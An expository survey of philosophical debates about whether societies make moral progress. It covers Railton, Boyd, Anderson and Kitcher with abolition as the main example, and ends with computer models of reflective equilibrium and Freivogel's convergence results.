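Boyd must also explain why people's moral beliefs were ever accurate enough to improve. He thinks evolution made people fairly good at recognising their own and others' needs. Most people believed that morality came from God. Boyd thinks this belief was false but did not prevent them from learning about morality, just as biologists before Darwin learned a great deal of anatomy while believing that God had designed each animal.

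He thinks sympathy both helps people notice how others are doing and makes them care. If Ted had no sympathy for Fred, he would probably misjudge how badly off Fred was. The link is not perfect, because a good con artist may understand his victims very well without sympathizing with them. Boyd and Railton both accept that someone could know all the moral facts and have no reason to act on them.

### Whether injustice helped to end slavery

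The political philosopher Joshua Cohen (1997), in *The arc of the moral universe*, applied similar reasoning to slavery. As Michael Blake (2012) summarises the argument in a review of *The Arc of the Moral Universe and Other Essays*, slavery was unjust because it conflicted with the "material well-being, autonomy, and dignity" of slaves. These same facts led slaves to resist, at considerable cost to their owners, and led others to oppose slavery on moral grounds. So the injustice of slavery helps explain why it ended.

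Slavery's injustice can be only part of the explanation for its end. Slavery was unjust in every century in which it existed, so its injustice cannot explain why it ended when it did. Railton himself points out that plantation slavery in the Americas began late in history and lasted for hundreds of years. Injustice may explain why slavery was always hard to maintain, and therefore vulnerable when other things changed, such as when a political campaign against it began in Britain.

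Historians and philosophers disagree about how much the vulnerability mattered. Christopher Brown, a historian of abolition, argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that abolition was not bound to happen as people became richer and better educated. Hanno Sauer is more optimistic, and argues in *Moral Teleology* that some mechanisms consistently push societies towards moral improvement. Both could be partly right, since these mechanisms may be consistent but too weak to decide the outcome.

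Blake doubts that injustice is as fragile as Cohen suggests, because people are good at persuading themselves that an unjust institution is just. One of his examples is economic inequality in the United States, which persists with the support of many people who lose by it. This example will persuade only readers who already agree that the inequality is unjust. His stronger example is the Jim Crow laws, which brought back many of the features that had made slavery repugnant after federal troops left the American South. Much of the harm therefore continued even though slavery had been formally abolished.

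### Whose suffering creates pressure

The pressure to change a rule depends on how much trouble its victims can cause, which may have little to do with how much they suffer. Suppose cleaning its waste would cost the mill $100,000 a year, and the owners will do it only if the trouble they face would cost them more. Suppose also, for simplicity, that money measures everyone's interests. The table shows four separate cases.

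| Who suffers from the dye | Harm per year | Trouble they can cause per year | Does the mill clean up? | Should it, on Railton's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing families with a union | $300,000 | $150,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Fishing families who are scattered and afraid | $300,000 | $20,000 | No | Yes |
| A hotel owner whose brother is the mayor | $40,000 | $150,000 | Yes | No |
| People who will live there in fifty years | $300,000 | $0 | No | Yes |

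Railton accepts most of this. At most, he predicts an uneven trend towards including the interests of groups that can mobilise to some degree. He expects prevailing moral views to be bad where large conflicts of interest coincide with large differences in power. He also defines rightness independently of who wins the struggle, so he does not have to say that the hotel owner deserved to win.

But this separation makes unrest poor evidence on its own. Someone who sees the mill give in cannot tell whether the town has corrected a mistake or made one unless she can estimate the harm some other way. Railton uses history more cautiously, suggesting that people have grounds to question a moral intuition if the pressures that bring neglected interests into account played no significant part in producing it. For example, the townspeople might be less confident that the river belongs to the mill if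 they learned that this belief dates from a time when only mill owners could vote.

Silence is even harder to interpret. The families might be content, or frightened, or so used to dirty water that they no longer imagine anything better. Railton says that neglected interests create a *potential* for unrest, which repression or upbringing may keep hidden. This is plausible, but it could make the theory impossible to refute, because a revolt would confirm it and quiet could always be explained by repression. Testing the theory requires an auxiliary assumption, stated in advance, about when the potential should turn into action. Railton hoped that historians such as Barrington Moore and Charles Tilly, who studied why oppressed groups rebel, would help supply one.

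Babies, future generations and pigs cannot organise. Railton mentions the first two, and says that they depend on other people coming to treat those interests as part of their own, much as a young woman does when she saves for her old age. This does happen, even for animals, and many countries have laws against cruelty to them. But sympathy is selective, and Eric may feel a great deal of it for dogs and very little for the pigs he eats. Railton also describes his moral point of view as impartial "yet human", which leaves it unclear whether the pigs' own interests would count.

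### Whether wrongness or hardship causes the unrest

Railton thinks we should accept moral properties only if they help explain what happens. Neil Sinclair (2006) argues in *Two Kinds of Naturalism in Ethics* that, on Railton's own definition, they do not.

Whether the mill town could be unstable because its arrangements are wrong depends on what wrongness is. It might be the tendency of an arrangement to provoke disapproval in fully informed, impartial people. But hardly any such people exist, and disapproval that nobody feels cannot cause riots. Wrongness might instead be whatever feature of the arrangement would make such people disapprove. That feature could cause instability, but Sinclair points out that it may vary from case to case. If wrong arrangements had nothing in common except that ideal judges would dislike them, we could not infer an arrangement's other effects from knowing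 that it was wrong.

Railton's best candidate for a common feature is that wrong arrangements "discount" some people's interests. Sinclair considers what this could mean:

- It could mean leaving their interests unsatisfied. That might well cause unrest, but it isn't always wrong. In a drought, even the fairest rationing leaves some farmers short of water.
- It could mean failing to count their interests equally. That may always be wrong, but it need not cause unrest. The rulers of a rich country might think only about high earners and still happen to make everyone comfortable.
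- It could mean both together. But Sinclair thinks that people whose needs go unmet will be just as restless whether or not officials considered them first. If so, the unmet needs explain the unrest and the unequal treatment adds nothing.

A naturalist can reply that useful generalisations often have exceptions, as Railton accepts in later work that Sinclair quotes. Groups whose interests nobody considers seldom get what they need, so unequal consideration could cause unrest fairly reliably, even if a few rich countries avoid it.

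Sinclair's last step also looks psychologically doubtful. Farmers may put up with a drought and then riot when they discover that a neighbour has been hiding a well. This would fit the historians' finding that people often rebel over the loss of a customary right. But it does not rescue Railton, because the farmers act on their belief that someone has cheated them, and that belief could be false.

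Sinclair offers naturalists a more modest position, on which moral facts only need to explain moral *beliefs*. In his example, Donnie learned from his mother as a child that one thing was right, but changes his mind when he realises that informed and impartial people would approve of something else. If rightness is what such people would approve of, then rightness helps to explain his new belief. This would preserve moral knowledge, but Donnie had to work out the answer. Railton's theory was attractive because it suggested that societies might sometimes learn as Lonnie could, by improving without understanding anything.

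### Moral Twin Earth

Even if social rationality or Boyd's cluster of goods explains a great deal, it may not be what people are talking about when they use moral words. Boyd's answer relies on a theory of how words refer. "Water" referred to H2O long before anyone knew any chemistry, because that was what people were drinking and washing in. Boyd thinks "good" likewise refers to the property that regulates how people use the word over time, and that this property is the cluster of human goods. If he is right, people with very different ideas about goodness can be talking about the same thing, and some of them can be wrong about it.

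The philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons objected to this in the early 1990s. They adapted Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about a planet whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical structure. The inhabitants call it "water". If a visitor from Earth says "water is H2O" and a local says "no, it isn't", they do not really disagree, because they are talking about different liquids.

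On Horgan and Timmons's Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" and "wrong" as we do, to praise and blame and to decide how to act, but they feel more guilt and less sympathy than we do. As a result, a property that fits a morality of strict duties regulates their moral words, while one that concerns consequences regulates ours. Suppose a visitor from Earth says that it is right to kill one person to save five, and a local says that it is wrong. On Boyd's theory of reference, both could be speaking the truth about different properties. Yet they seem to disagree, so Horgan and Timmons conclude that "right" does not refer in the way "water" does.

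Boyd could reply by appealing to his claim that translators recognise a foreign word as moral partly because people use it to discuss human goods and harms. If people on Moral Twin Earth use their word this way, perhaps the same cluster regulates both languages and one side has made more mistakes. He gives a similar account of the divine right of kings. The doctrine served kings' interests only because talk of rights usually had something to do with people's real needs. This reply is less convincing if the inhabitants of Moral Twin Earth are so unlike us that their needs differ from ours.

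Other naturalists accept that the two words refer to different things, but say that the speakers still disagree about what to do. That explains the quarrel, but it allows both speakers to be right, which is close to relativism. The philosopher Janice Dowell instead questions the evidence, arguing that knowing English does not make anyone an authority on what words mean in an imaginary language.

The objection threatens Railton less, because he offers his definition as a reform and does not claim that it captures what everyone already means. He grants that people can still ask whether a socially rational practice is right, and thinks they should judge his definition by how useful and illuminating it is. But this also means that someone who rejects the definition may have no reason to care about the evidence. A believer in the divine right of kings could agree that the king's rule neglects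 the peasants' interests and causes revolts, yet deny that this counts against his rule.

### David and the music festival

*An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) returns to the first step, the definition of what is good for one person. Lonnie's case seems easy because everybody wants to be healthy, but people also value some things for their own sake that others do not care about. David, another miserable traveller, wants to turn on the radio, although it has only boring news. He does not know that there is a music festival near his apartment. Would David-Plus want him to want to go?

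Zhuang thinks that every answer creates a problem:

- If the facts about David do not tell us, his good seems to rest on some unexplained desire of his own, and the definition becomes circular.
- If we can tell because David already loves music, then his good depends on his present state of mind, and so is not independent of him as Railton requires.
- If we can tell because David-Plus would love music, it isn't clear why this gives the actual David, who may feel nothing for it, any reason to go.

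Railton can answer the second problem. He claimed that a person's good does not depend merely on what people think it is, which allows it to depend on that person's psychology. David may be wrong about whether he would enjoy the festival, just as he may be wrong about his weight. The first problem is also weaker than it looks, because a fact can exist when nobody knows it. Zhuang responds to this point that the definition would still contain an unexplained desire. But Railton could say that the desire depends on facts about David's brain and history that nobody has yet worked out.

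The third problem is harder. If David would enjoy the festival as he is now, he has a reason to go that he doesn't know about, just as Lonnie has a reason to drink clear fluids. But he might come to love music only after years of listening that changed him in other ways too. It is then unclear whether David-Plus should judge by David's current tastes or by the ones he could acquire.

Zhuang argues that even in Lonnie's case we know what Lonnie-Plus would choose only because we share Lonnie's interest in health. David can still learn by experience, since he might walk past the festival and find that he loves it. But Zhuang's point is a problem for anyone who has to weigh the interests of people unlike herself, as Railton's definition of rightness requires. The mill owner can guess that the fishing families need to eat, but he is less likely to guess what the river means to them unless they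 tell him.

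## Learning from moral practice and from protest

Railton's mill town could improve its rules without anyone understanding why. Pragmatist philosophers think people can also improve their rules on purpose. They treat a moral outlook as a proposal about how to live, which people test by living that way and noticing what goes wrong.

### Experiments in living

John Stuart Mill named the idea in *Of Individuality as One of the Elements of Well Being*, a chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that because people are fallible, there should be "different experiments of living", so that people can find out what a way of life is worth by trying it. He limited this to conduct that does not primarily concern others, which would include joining a commune to see whether it suits you but not buying a slave.

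Mill had already lived through one such experiment. His father raised him on Jeremy Bentham's theory that pleasure is the only good, and expected the right education to make him take pleasure in everyone's happiness. But at twenty, Mill took pleasure in nothing. Liberty Fund's *Mill on Ethics & Religion* quotes his description of himself as stranded "with a well-equipped ship and a rudder, but no sail". Bentham could have blamed overwork rather than his theory, since Mill had started Greek at three. Mill still believed that happiness is the test of conduct, but decided that people reach it only by aiming at something else.

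The American pragmatist John Dewey extended the idea to all judgments of value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, he read such a judgment as a prediction that acting in a certain way will have certain consequences and that people will value those consequences. Suppose a woman discovers that ice cream gives her stomach aches. She could give it up, take pills, or buy a lactose-free kind. She guesses that the lactose-free kind will suit her best, tries it, and finds out whether she was right. The trial may also change what she wants, so that she no longer misses regular ice cream.

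Dewey treated moral rules in the same way. He counted regrets, complaints and the disapproval of onlookers as evidence for or against them, but he did not take all of it at face value. A complaint may be unreasonable, and a regret may only reflect an old habit that has not yet faded. He thought people in authority were especially poor judges, because they tend to assume that whatever they can enforce is right, and they seldom hear what others need. Welchman (2010), in *Dewey's moral philosophy*, explains that for Dewey value judgments can be true or false in a practical sense without any specifically moral facts. Anti-realists can therefore use Dewey's method too.

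### What slavery's defenders did not see

Animal Charity Evaluators notes that in the mid-eighteenth century, slavery looked triumphant in colonial America and West Indian sugar was making huge fortunes. Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807 and ended slavery in most of the Empire in the 1830s. Most people now see this as moral learning. In *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, Anderson (2013) asks how anyone can know that without first assuming that the modern view is right.

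Elizabeth Anderson, an American philosopher who follows Dewey, begins with the bias of people who gain from a rule and have the power to enforce it, since they rarely have to answer objections. In a podcast interview, the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she describes the "endless volumes" in which American slaveholders claimed that their slaves were happier than Northern wage workers. Many of them believed it. Moral argument did little to change their minds, because they could accept the abolitionists' principles and apply them differently. For example, a slaveholder could respond to the Golden Rule by saying that if he were a slave, he would want a kind master.

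Abolitionists were biased too. The French philosopher Condorcet wanted women to have equal rights immediately, but he proposed a timetable for emancipation that would have kept many people in slavery for decades, partly to spare their owners from ruin. The Acton Institute's *Heroes and Monsters* reports that William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament, wrote in 1807 that slaves were "as yet incapable" of enjoying freedom. *Those who wish to see the Slave System decline* (Bell-Romero, 2025) describes Cambridge abolitionists who wanted to proceed gradually because they feared another Haitian Revolution. These men had concluded that slavery was wrong, but they gave the owners' losses and fears more weight than years of the slaves' lives.

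Anderson thinks that slaves and ordinary citizens corrected such biases mostly through their actions. Slaves kept escaping to the North, while there was no similar flow of free workers to the South seeking to become slaves. Slaves who stayed broke tools, left plantations without a pass, and killed and ate their owners' pigs. In Britain, about 390,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade in 1792, many of them in Manchester, which profited from the trade. Others gave up West Indian sugar. After a large slave rising in Jamaica at the end of 1831, the authorities executed more than 300 people, and it became much harder to tell the British public that slaves were content. Anderson calls such action "contention", which combines complaint with disruption so that the powerful can't just wait for the complaint to pass.

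The escapes are good evidence against the factual claim that slaves were better off than free workers. Anderson also thinks that mass protest is evidence that a practice is wrong, because she understands moral principles as rules that everyone could agree to live under. If hundreds of thousands of people organise against a practice, they show that not everyone could agree to it. But the slaveholders did not agree to abolition either. If every refusal counts equally, neither slavery nor freedom passes the test. Anderson needs to add the moral judgment that slaves had better reasons to refuse than their owners did.

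Protest can also make rules worse. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, a response to Anderson, points out that social movements can be reactionary. For example, Parliament passed a law in 1753 allowing Jews to be naturalised, then repealed it within a year because of a public outcry. Anderson could answer that contention corrects bias only when it comes from people who live under the rule and have little power over it, which was not true of the crowds of 1753.

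Protest does not always bring people together. In *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong*, a lecture on Protestant history, Ryrie (2015) describes an old consensus that slavery was a fact of life and a tolerable evil. As some Protestants attacked slavery more forcefully, others began to defend it as noble. In the United States, the two sides moved apart for decades and then fought a war.

### Emancipation as an experiment

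Slavery's defenders predicted that freed slaves would refuse to work or would take revenge on their former owners. Britain first replaced slavery with an "apprenticeship" that forced most freed slaves to keep working for those owners, without pay for much of the week. The apprenticeship ended in 1838, and the predicted massacres did not happen. In Jamaica, however, sugar production fell steeply, partly because many freed people preferred to grow food on their own land.

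*The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) treats the struggles over work that followed emancipation in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as part of the experiment. Many white abolitionists had worked out in advance what free labour should be, and their version was fairly restrictive. The freed people contested it, ended up with more freedom than those abolitionists' arguments would have given them, and partly corrected racist beliefs about black people.

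In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) calls this a correction because people can judge a change by the process that produced it. She compares moral inquiry with a drug trial. A doctor who hopes a drug works may see improvements that are not there, so researchers don't tell the doctor which patients received it. This gives them more confidence in the result, even though they didn't know beforehand whether the drug worked. Similarly, Anderson gives more credit to a moral view that people reach after the powerful have had to answer those beneath them, and after both have lived with the alternative. She doesn't claim that such a view must be true. If a king had abolished slavery on a whim, the result might have been just as good, but people wouldn't have learned much from it.

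British abolition is only one case, so it gives limited support to a general method. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Christopher Brown says that slaves revolted in many civilisations, but no lasting moral campaign against slavery appeared before the British one. Resistance by slaves has therefore seldom been enough to produce such a campaign. This counts against any claim that contention usually works, but it leaves open whether British abolition corrected a moral error.

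### Kitcher on failures of altruism

Philip Kitcher, another pragmatist, tells a much longer history in *The Ethical Project* (2011). Rottschaefer (2012) sets out Kitcher's theory in *The Moral Realism of Pragmatic Naturalism*. Early humans lived in small groups and had some sympathy for each other, but this sympathy often failed. One man might keep all the meat while his neighbour went hungry. Kitcher calls this an altruism failure, and thinks people invented ethics to deal with such failures by agreeing on rules and teaching them to their children. The rules then made new roles and richer lives possible, which brought new conflicts.

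On this view a moral code improves as a tool does, by doing its job better, and people can improve it without first knowing any moral truths. Kitcher reverses the usual order and explains moral truth in terms of progress. On his account, the true rules are roughly those that people adopt in making progress and keep through all later progress.

Kitcher's main example is John Woolman, an eighteenth-century Quaker who felt uneasy about slavery and discussed it with other Quakers until many of them shared his view. Woolman had seen people suffer and thought about his religion, but Kitcher finds no sign that he had perceived a new moral fact. Kitcher concludes that realists cannot explain how anyone gets from noticing suffering to knowing that slavery is wrong.

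Rottschaefer, a realist, replies that Woolman's unease responded to something real. Quakers would have condemned such violence at once if the victims had been free. He cites research finding that parents teach moral rules more successfully when they point out the harm a child has done than when they mainly threaten the child or withdraw affection. If Sonia hits her baby brother and her mother draws attention to his crying, his distress helps to teach her that hitting is wrong. This is decent evidence that harm shapes moral beliefs, but weaker evidence that wrongness does, because the mother had already decided that hitting was wrong when she chose what to point out.

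Kitcher's theory also has trouble explaining why extending sympathy to strangers is progress, as he thinks it is. The members of a tribe can share their meat fairly and live by raiding the next valley. If the job of ethics was to keep the peace within a group, the raiders' code may do it very well.

### Popper and Deutsch on removing errors

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, thought that people could improve their moral standards without knowing what the right ones were. In an essay he added to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* in 1961, he argued that no test can prove a moral standard right, just as none can prove a scientific theory true, but that people can still find faults in both and try to do better. He preferred small reforms to grand plans because people can usually see what went wrong with a small reform and undo it. He also thought people would agree more easily about which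 evils were intolerable than about what an ideal society would be like.

The physicist David Deutsch defends a similar view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He accepts Hume's point that nobody can deduce an "ought" from an "is", but replies that nobody can deduce a scientific theory from observations either. In both cases people guess, then criticise their guesses. They can criticise moral views because these come with explanations of how the world works, and those explanations can be bad. In 1851, for example, a Louisiana doctor called Samuel Cartwright claimed that slaves ran away because of "drapetomania", a disease he had invented, and anyone could criticise that claim as medicine. Deutsch thinks one of the worst moral errors is to destroy the means of correcting errors, such as free criticism.

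Cartwright wanted to believe that slavery suited slaves, so he needed a disease to explain why they ran away. A more candid slaveholder could have said that slaves ran away because they hated slavery, and that he meant to keep them anyway. His explanation would have been correct, so criticizing it would not have challenged his values.

### Testing a principle on oneself

One person can run a much smaller test. In *Moral Experiments*, Rio Popper and Hänni (2023) give an example in which Alice asks a friend how she looks in an unflattering new dress. The friend would normally lie, because he thinks that is morally better. This time he tells the truth, expecting to feel that he has done something slightly wrong. Alice is a little hurt, thanks him and changes her dress, as he predicted, but he does not feel that he has done wrong. Because only his prediction about his own moral reaction failed,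 he becomes less confident that he ought to lie in such cases.

Popper and Hänni doubt that imagining a moral situation is a good enough substitute for experiencing it. They describe a study in which people chose between letting five mice receive an electric shock and shocking one mouse instead. People who believed the mice were real were more willing to shock the one than those who only considered the question in theory. A person who finds a thought experiment unpleasant can stop thinking about it and nobody suffers, so there is less pressure to get the answer right. The study suggests that people predict their own choices badly, but not that the choices they make under pressure are better. Popper and Hänni knew of no experiment on whether facing a real dilemma changes how people handle the next one.

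They accept that these tests risk wronging someone. The friend can learn much about whether honesty is wrong here only if there is a fair chance that it is, and if it is, he wrongs Alice. They think the knowledge is often worth the risk, and would punish people less for mistakes that teach something, including in new fields such as gene editing and artificial intelligence. Mill would probably have objected, since his experimenters were supposed to take risks mainly with their own lives.

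A changed reaction may also be a worse one. A salesman may feel sick the first time he cheats a customer and feel nothing by the tenth. If he only compares what he expected to feel with what he now feels, he will conclude that cheating is not so bad. To avoid this, he needs some way to tell whether his conscience has become more accurate or just duller.

Catherine Wilson, in *Metaethics from a First Person Standpoint* (2016), compares moral mistakes with the mistakes people make about their own good. She has drunk too much and sent angry letters that damaged her own interests. Sometimes she did not know enough about what she was dealing with, sometimes her emotions were too strong, and sometimes a host urged another glass on her. She thinks moral mistakes have much the same causes, along with partiality towards oneself and bad habits of judgment, such as assuming that people deserve their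 misfortunes. In both cases, people can learn more about the world and watch for the tendencies that have misled them before.

The comparison fails when a mistake hurts someone other than the person who makes it. Someone who drinks too much gets the hangover himself, but someone who exploits his employees may feel fine and has to learn of the harm from them. Wilson therefore recommends paying attention to grievances, but warns that some complaints are insincere and that many people who are wronged say nothing.

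She also notes that a theory that predicted all her moral judgments would be a good theory of her judgments but might still be false as a theory of morality. By the same reasoning, Alice's friend has learned how he responds to being honest, and a realist will say that whether he should have been honest is a separate question. A Humean constructivist, who thinks a person's reasons come from his own values, can say that the friend has learned most of what there was to learn.

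### Who decides that an experiment has failed

People need a standard of success to judge an experiment in living, and the standard seems to be just what they disagree about. In Jamaica, planters saw the empty cane fields and called emancipation a failure. A family that had left the estate to farm its own hillside could agree with the planters about how much sugar the island produced and still call emancipation a success.

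Dewey replies that nobody needs a standard from outside practice. A woman walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. She could cross on a log, but it is narrow at one end, her balance is bad, and a hungry-looking bear is on the other side. She decides that she no longer wants to go. Her goal was never fixed, since she could not know what it was worth until she knew what reaching it would involve. Dewey admits that she relies on her wish to avoid injury without questioning it, but she could question it on another day. This seems right as an account of how one person learns, and astronomers also rely on some claims while they test others.

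Dewey's method works less well between people. The planter's problem was a shortage of labour, which the freed people caused by solving their own problem. Both sides could revise their aims as Dewey recommends and still never agree. Dewey would say that intelligent moral inquiry has to respond to everyone's claims, but the planter can ask why he should care about that kind of inquiry.

Anderson's reply, that we should judge the process and not the result, also depends on who takes part. One reason to include the freed people is that they knew what slavery and freedom were like, which does not assume that slavery was wrong. Anyone who says that slaves are contented has to treat what slaves say and do as evidence, whatever their own moral views. But Anderson also wants the freed people's satisfaction to count as much as the planters', a moral premise that many planters rejected.

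How much this matters depends on what the opponents believe. The slaveholders in Anderson's "endless volumes" claimed that slavery was good for slaves, so the evidence of slaves' lives could refute them on their own terms, but it could not refute an owner who did not care that his slaves were miserable. The fact that so many owners argued that slavery was good for slaves suggests that they felt they owed somebody a justification.

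### Why earlier societies missed it

Anyone who calls abolition a correction should be able to explain why the mistake lasted so long. Nicholas Smyth raises this problem in *Moral Knowledge and the Genealogy of Error*. If a child thinks a stick in water is bent, an adult can explain the mistake by describing how things look under water. Smyth calls such an explanation a "theory of error" (unrelated to Mackie's error theory). People who credit their own moral views to reason or experience need one. Slaveholding societies also had reason and experience, so having them cannot by itself explain why one group got things right and the other did not.

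People often explain past moral errors as mistakes about the facts. The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse, for example, attributes much sexism to false beliefs about women's ability to reason. Smyth answers that people often adopt the factual belief to defend a moral view they already hold. A man who detests cockroaches may say that they spread disease, but he would probably still detest them if someone proved that they didn't. According to Smyth, people began to look for complex psychological justifications for their contempt for other groups only in the eighteenth century, when the contempt was already very old. Cartwright's disease fits this pattern.

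Another suggestion is that self-interest, class and religion distorted people's judgment. Smyth agrees, but sees no evidence that modern beliefs are free of these influences. The idea that all people are equal owes a good deal to the Christian belief that all souls are equal before God, and it served the interests of the lower and middle classes.

Anderson's work suggests an answer to this. Everyone has interests, but not everyone can ignore people who object to what they do. A Roman senator did not have to answer slaves in public, whereas a British politician in 1833 had to deal with a mass movement against slavery. This affects how reliable their opinions were, because the politician had far more chance of hearing what was wrong with his. This answer also implies that people today are probably still mistaken about those who cannot organise or complain, though nobody can yet say how badly.

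Perhaps earlier societies recognized more of their own wrongs than Smyth supposes. The interviewee in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change* compares slavery to eating meat, which he thinks people know is cruel but do anyway because everyone does. The old consensus Ryrie describes is similar, since people who called slavery a tolerable evil had noticed it was an evil. Their mistake may have been to think that no society could do without slavery, and emancipation was direct evidence on that question. But this cannot be the whole explanation. Aristotle thought that some people were slaves by nature and were better off with masters, and Smyth mentions the Babylonians, who drowned women for adultery and do not seem to have regarded it as an evil of any kind.

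## Whether making moral views consistent brings people together

Aristotle's belief in natural slaves fitted well with his other views about reason, households and the purposes of nature. Making those views even more consistent might only have strengthened that belief. Yet this kind of consistency is a large part of the goal of reflective equilibrium, Rawls's method of adjusting principles and judgments until they fit together. Since 2021, philosophers have used computer models to study whether people who follow the method would come to agree.

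### Kelly and McGrath's objection

In a 2010 paper, Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath distinguished two kinds of convergence. *Intrapersonal* convergence means that one person, starting from one set of judgments, can reach only one equilibrium. *Interpersonal* convergence means that different people, starting from different judgments, all reach the same one. Interpersonal convergence requires intrapersonal convergence, because if Jane could reach either of two views, she might not reach the same one as Eric. But intrapersonal convergence doesn't guarantee interpersonal convergence, because Jane might be bound to reach one view about meat and Eric another.

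Kelly and McGrath granted for the sake of argument that each person has a unique reflective equilibrium, but denied that everyone has the same one, because people whose views start far apart may stay far apart however carefully they reason. They concluded that seeking reflective equilibrium is too weak a method to justify beliefs on its own, and that people should start only from judgments they are already justified in holding. Something other than reflective equilibrium then has to determine which judgments those are.

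Other critics go further and complain that there might be as many equilibria as starting points, so that almost anything could count as justified (reported in Freivogel 2023, *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*). This is a bigger problem for realists than for Humean constructivists, who expect people to reach different end points anyway.

### How the model scores a moral outlook

Critics and defenders argued about convergence for decades without an exact description of the method. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into rules that a computer can follow. Their model represents a topic as a list of sentences and their negations, and the valid arguments that connect them. A simulated person, or agent, accepts some of these sentences as her *commitments*. She also adopts a *theory*, a set of principles chosen from the same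 list. Her commitments may conflict in ways she has not noticed, but her theory must be consistent.

Three things make her outlook better:

- **Account:** what her theory implies matches what she believes.
- **Systematicity:** her theory implies a lot from few principles.
- **Faithfulness:** she keeps the commitments she started with.

These can conflict, since a simple theory may not fit everything she believes. The model therefore gives each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and combines them in a single score:

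Z = (weight × account) + (weight × systematicity) + (weight × faithfulness)

Each measure equals 1 minus the square of a shortfall. To find the shortfall in account, we add one point for every commitment the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for every implication the agent has not accepted, then divide by the number of questions in the topic. We find the shortfall in faithfulness the same way, with one point for every original commitment the agent has dropped or reversed and none for new ones. The shortfall in systematicity is the number of principles beyond the first, divided by the number of sentences the theory implies, including the principles.

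The agent first looks for the theory that scores highest with her present commitments. She then keeps that theory and looks for the commitments that score highest with it. She alternates between these steps until neither changes anything, choosing at random when options tie. She always stops eventually, because her score never falls and the number of possible combinations is finite.

She is in *full equilibrium* if, when she stops, no other combination of theory and commitments would score higher and her commitments are exactly what her theory implies.

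### The bystander and the trolley

Freivogel illustrates the model with four sentences from a debate about when it is right to kill one person to save several:

1. A judge must not have an innocent person executed to save five hostages from rioters.
2. A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
3. A bystander on a bridge must not push a man in front of the trolley to save five.
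4. A person must let five die if saving them requires killing one.

An agent starts by accepting sentences 1, 2 and 3 and has no opinion about 4. Sentence 4 implies 1 and 3 but contradicts 2. She weights account at 0.55, systematicity at 0.35 and faithfulness at 0.10.

Suppose she takes sentence 4 as her whole theory. It contradicts one of her commitments, for a penalty of 1, and it implies sentence 4 itself, which she has not yet accepted, for a penalty of 0.3. The shortfall is 1.3 ÷ 4, or 0.325, so the score for account is 1 − 0.325², or 0.894. Systematicity is perfect because the theory has only one principle. If she instead treated her three judgments as three separate principles, they would fit what she believes almost perfectly, but systematicity would fall to 0.75.

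| Stage | Theory | Commitments | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a theory | 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.942 |
| Choosing a theory | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.994 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.909 |
| End state | 4 | 1, not 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |

She adopts sentence 4. Then she revises her commitments to match it by accepting the principle and deciding that the bystander must not divert the trolley after all. This makes her commitments a little less faithful to her starting point, but the gain in account is larger. She has reached full equilibrium, and she has changed her mind about the bystander because a simple principle covered her other two judgments.

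The result depends on the weights. Suppose a second agent has the same commitments but weights account at 0.70, systematicity at 0.20 and faithfulness at 0.10. By the same formulas, she prefers to keep her three judgments as separate principles (0.946 against 0.926). She infers that sentence 4 is false and stops there, with a score of 0.95. The first agent's outlook would score 0.994 on her own weights, but she cannot reach it by changing only her theory or only her commitments.

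These two agents began with the same judgments and accepted the same arguments, yet they disagree about the bystander because one gave more weight to simplicity. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method requires particular weights, whether the right weights vary from topic to topic, or whether each person may choose her own. If people may choose their own, the method permits more disagreement.

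### Many starting points and fewer end points

To see how often agents agree, Freivogel generated 13,000 random topics, each with seven sentences and five to eight arguments. The sentences were placeholders with no subject matter. He gave each topic two agents with different random commitments, which made 26,000 setups. All the agents used the weights 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, which he chose because they often lead to full equilibrium.

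Even so, only 13,621 setups (52%) reached a full equilibrium. Freivogel measured agreement only among these, because an agent who stops short of full equilibrium could still improve her view, and critics can hardly blame the method for an outcome that doesn't meet its standard.

Of the setups that reached full equilibrium, 10,440 (77%) had only one such equilibrium. In the rest, the outcome depended on random choices between equally good options. Beisbart and colleagues describe a case like this, in which an agent starts with five commitments and has two attractive principles to choose between. Each principle implies three of the commitments and contradicts a fourth, and the principles contradict each other. The two resulting outlooks score equally well, so she ends up with one of them at random.

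In 2,444 pairs, each agent had exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of those pairs (27%) the two agents reached the same one. This result counts against the expectation that good reasoning eliminates disagreement, because the two agents in a pair accept all the same arguments. These can include arguments that depend on background facts, so the agents can also agree on those facts. In that case, factual ignorance can't explain their disagreement, which comes from their different starting commitments. Unlike these agents, though, real people don't start with random commitments, and the figure might be higher for them if they share many judgments to begin with.

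Freivogel also used less demanding measures, such as compatibility. Two outlooks are *compatible* if someone could accept everything in both without contradiction, as when Jane has a view about zoos and Eric has none. Of the pairs he compared, 7% were compatible at the start and 31% at the end. Some of this increase came from agents removing their own contradictions on the way to equilibrium, rather than moving toward each other's views. Many of the random starting sets contradicted themselves, which made them incompatible with every other set. Reflection also made 17% of the initially compatible pairs incompatible.

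Reflection raised the agents' average similarity from 0.46 to 0.57, on a scale where 1 means identical outlooks and 0 means opposite answers to every question. Two people who answered every question by tossing a coin would average 0.5, so the agents were still not very close after reflection.

The evidence against "anything goes" is stronger. For 30 of these random topics, Freivogel tried all 2,186 possible starting sets. In a typical topic, 870 of them led to a full equilibrium, but there were only 22 different end states. The method therefore rules out most outlooks, though it doesn't rule out any single opinion. In all 30 topics, every sentence was accepted in at least one end state and rejected in another, so flawless reflection could lead to either view of it, depending on the starting point.

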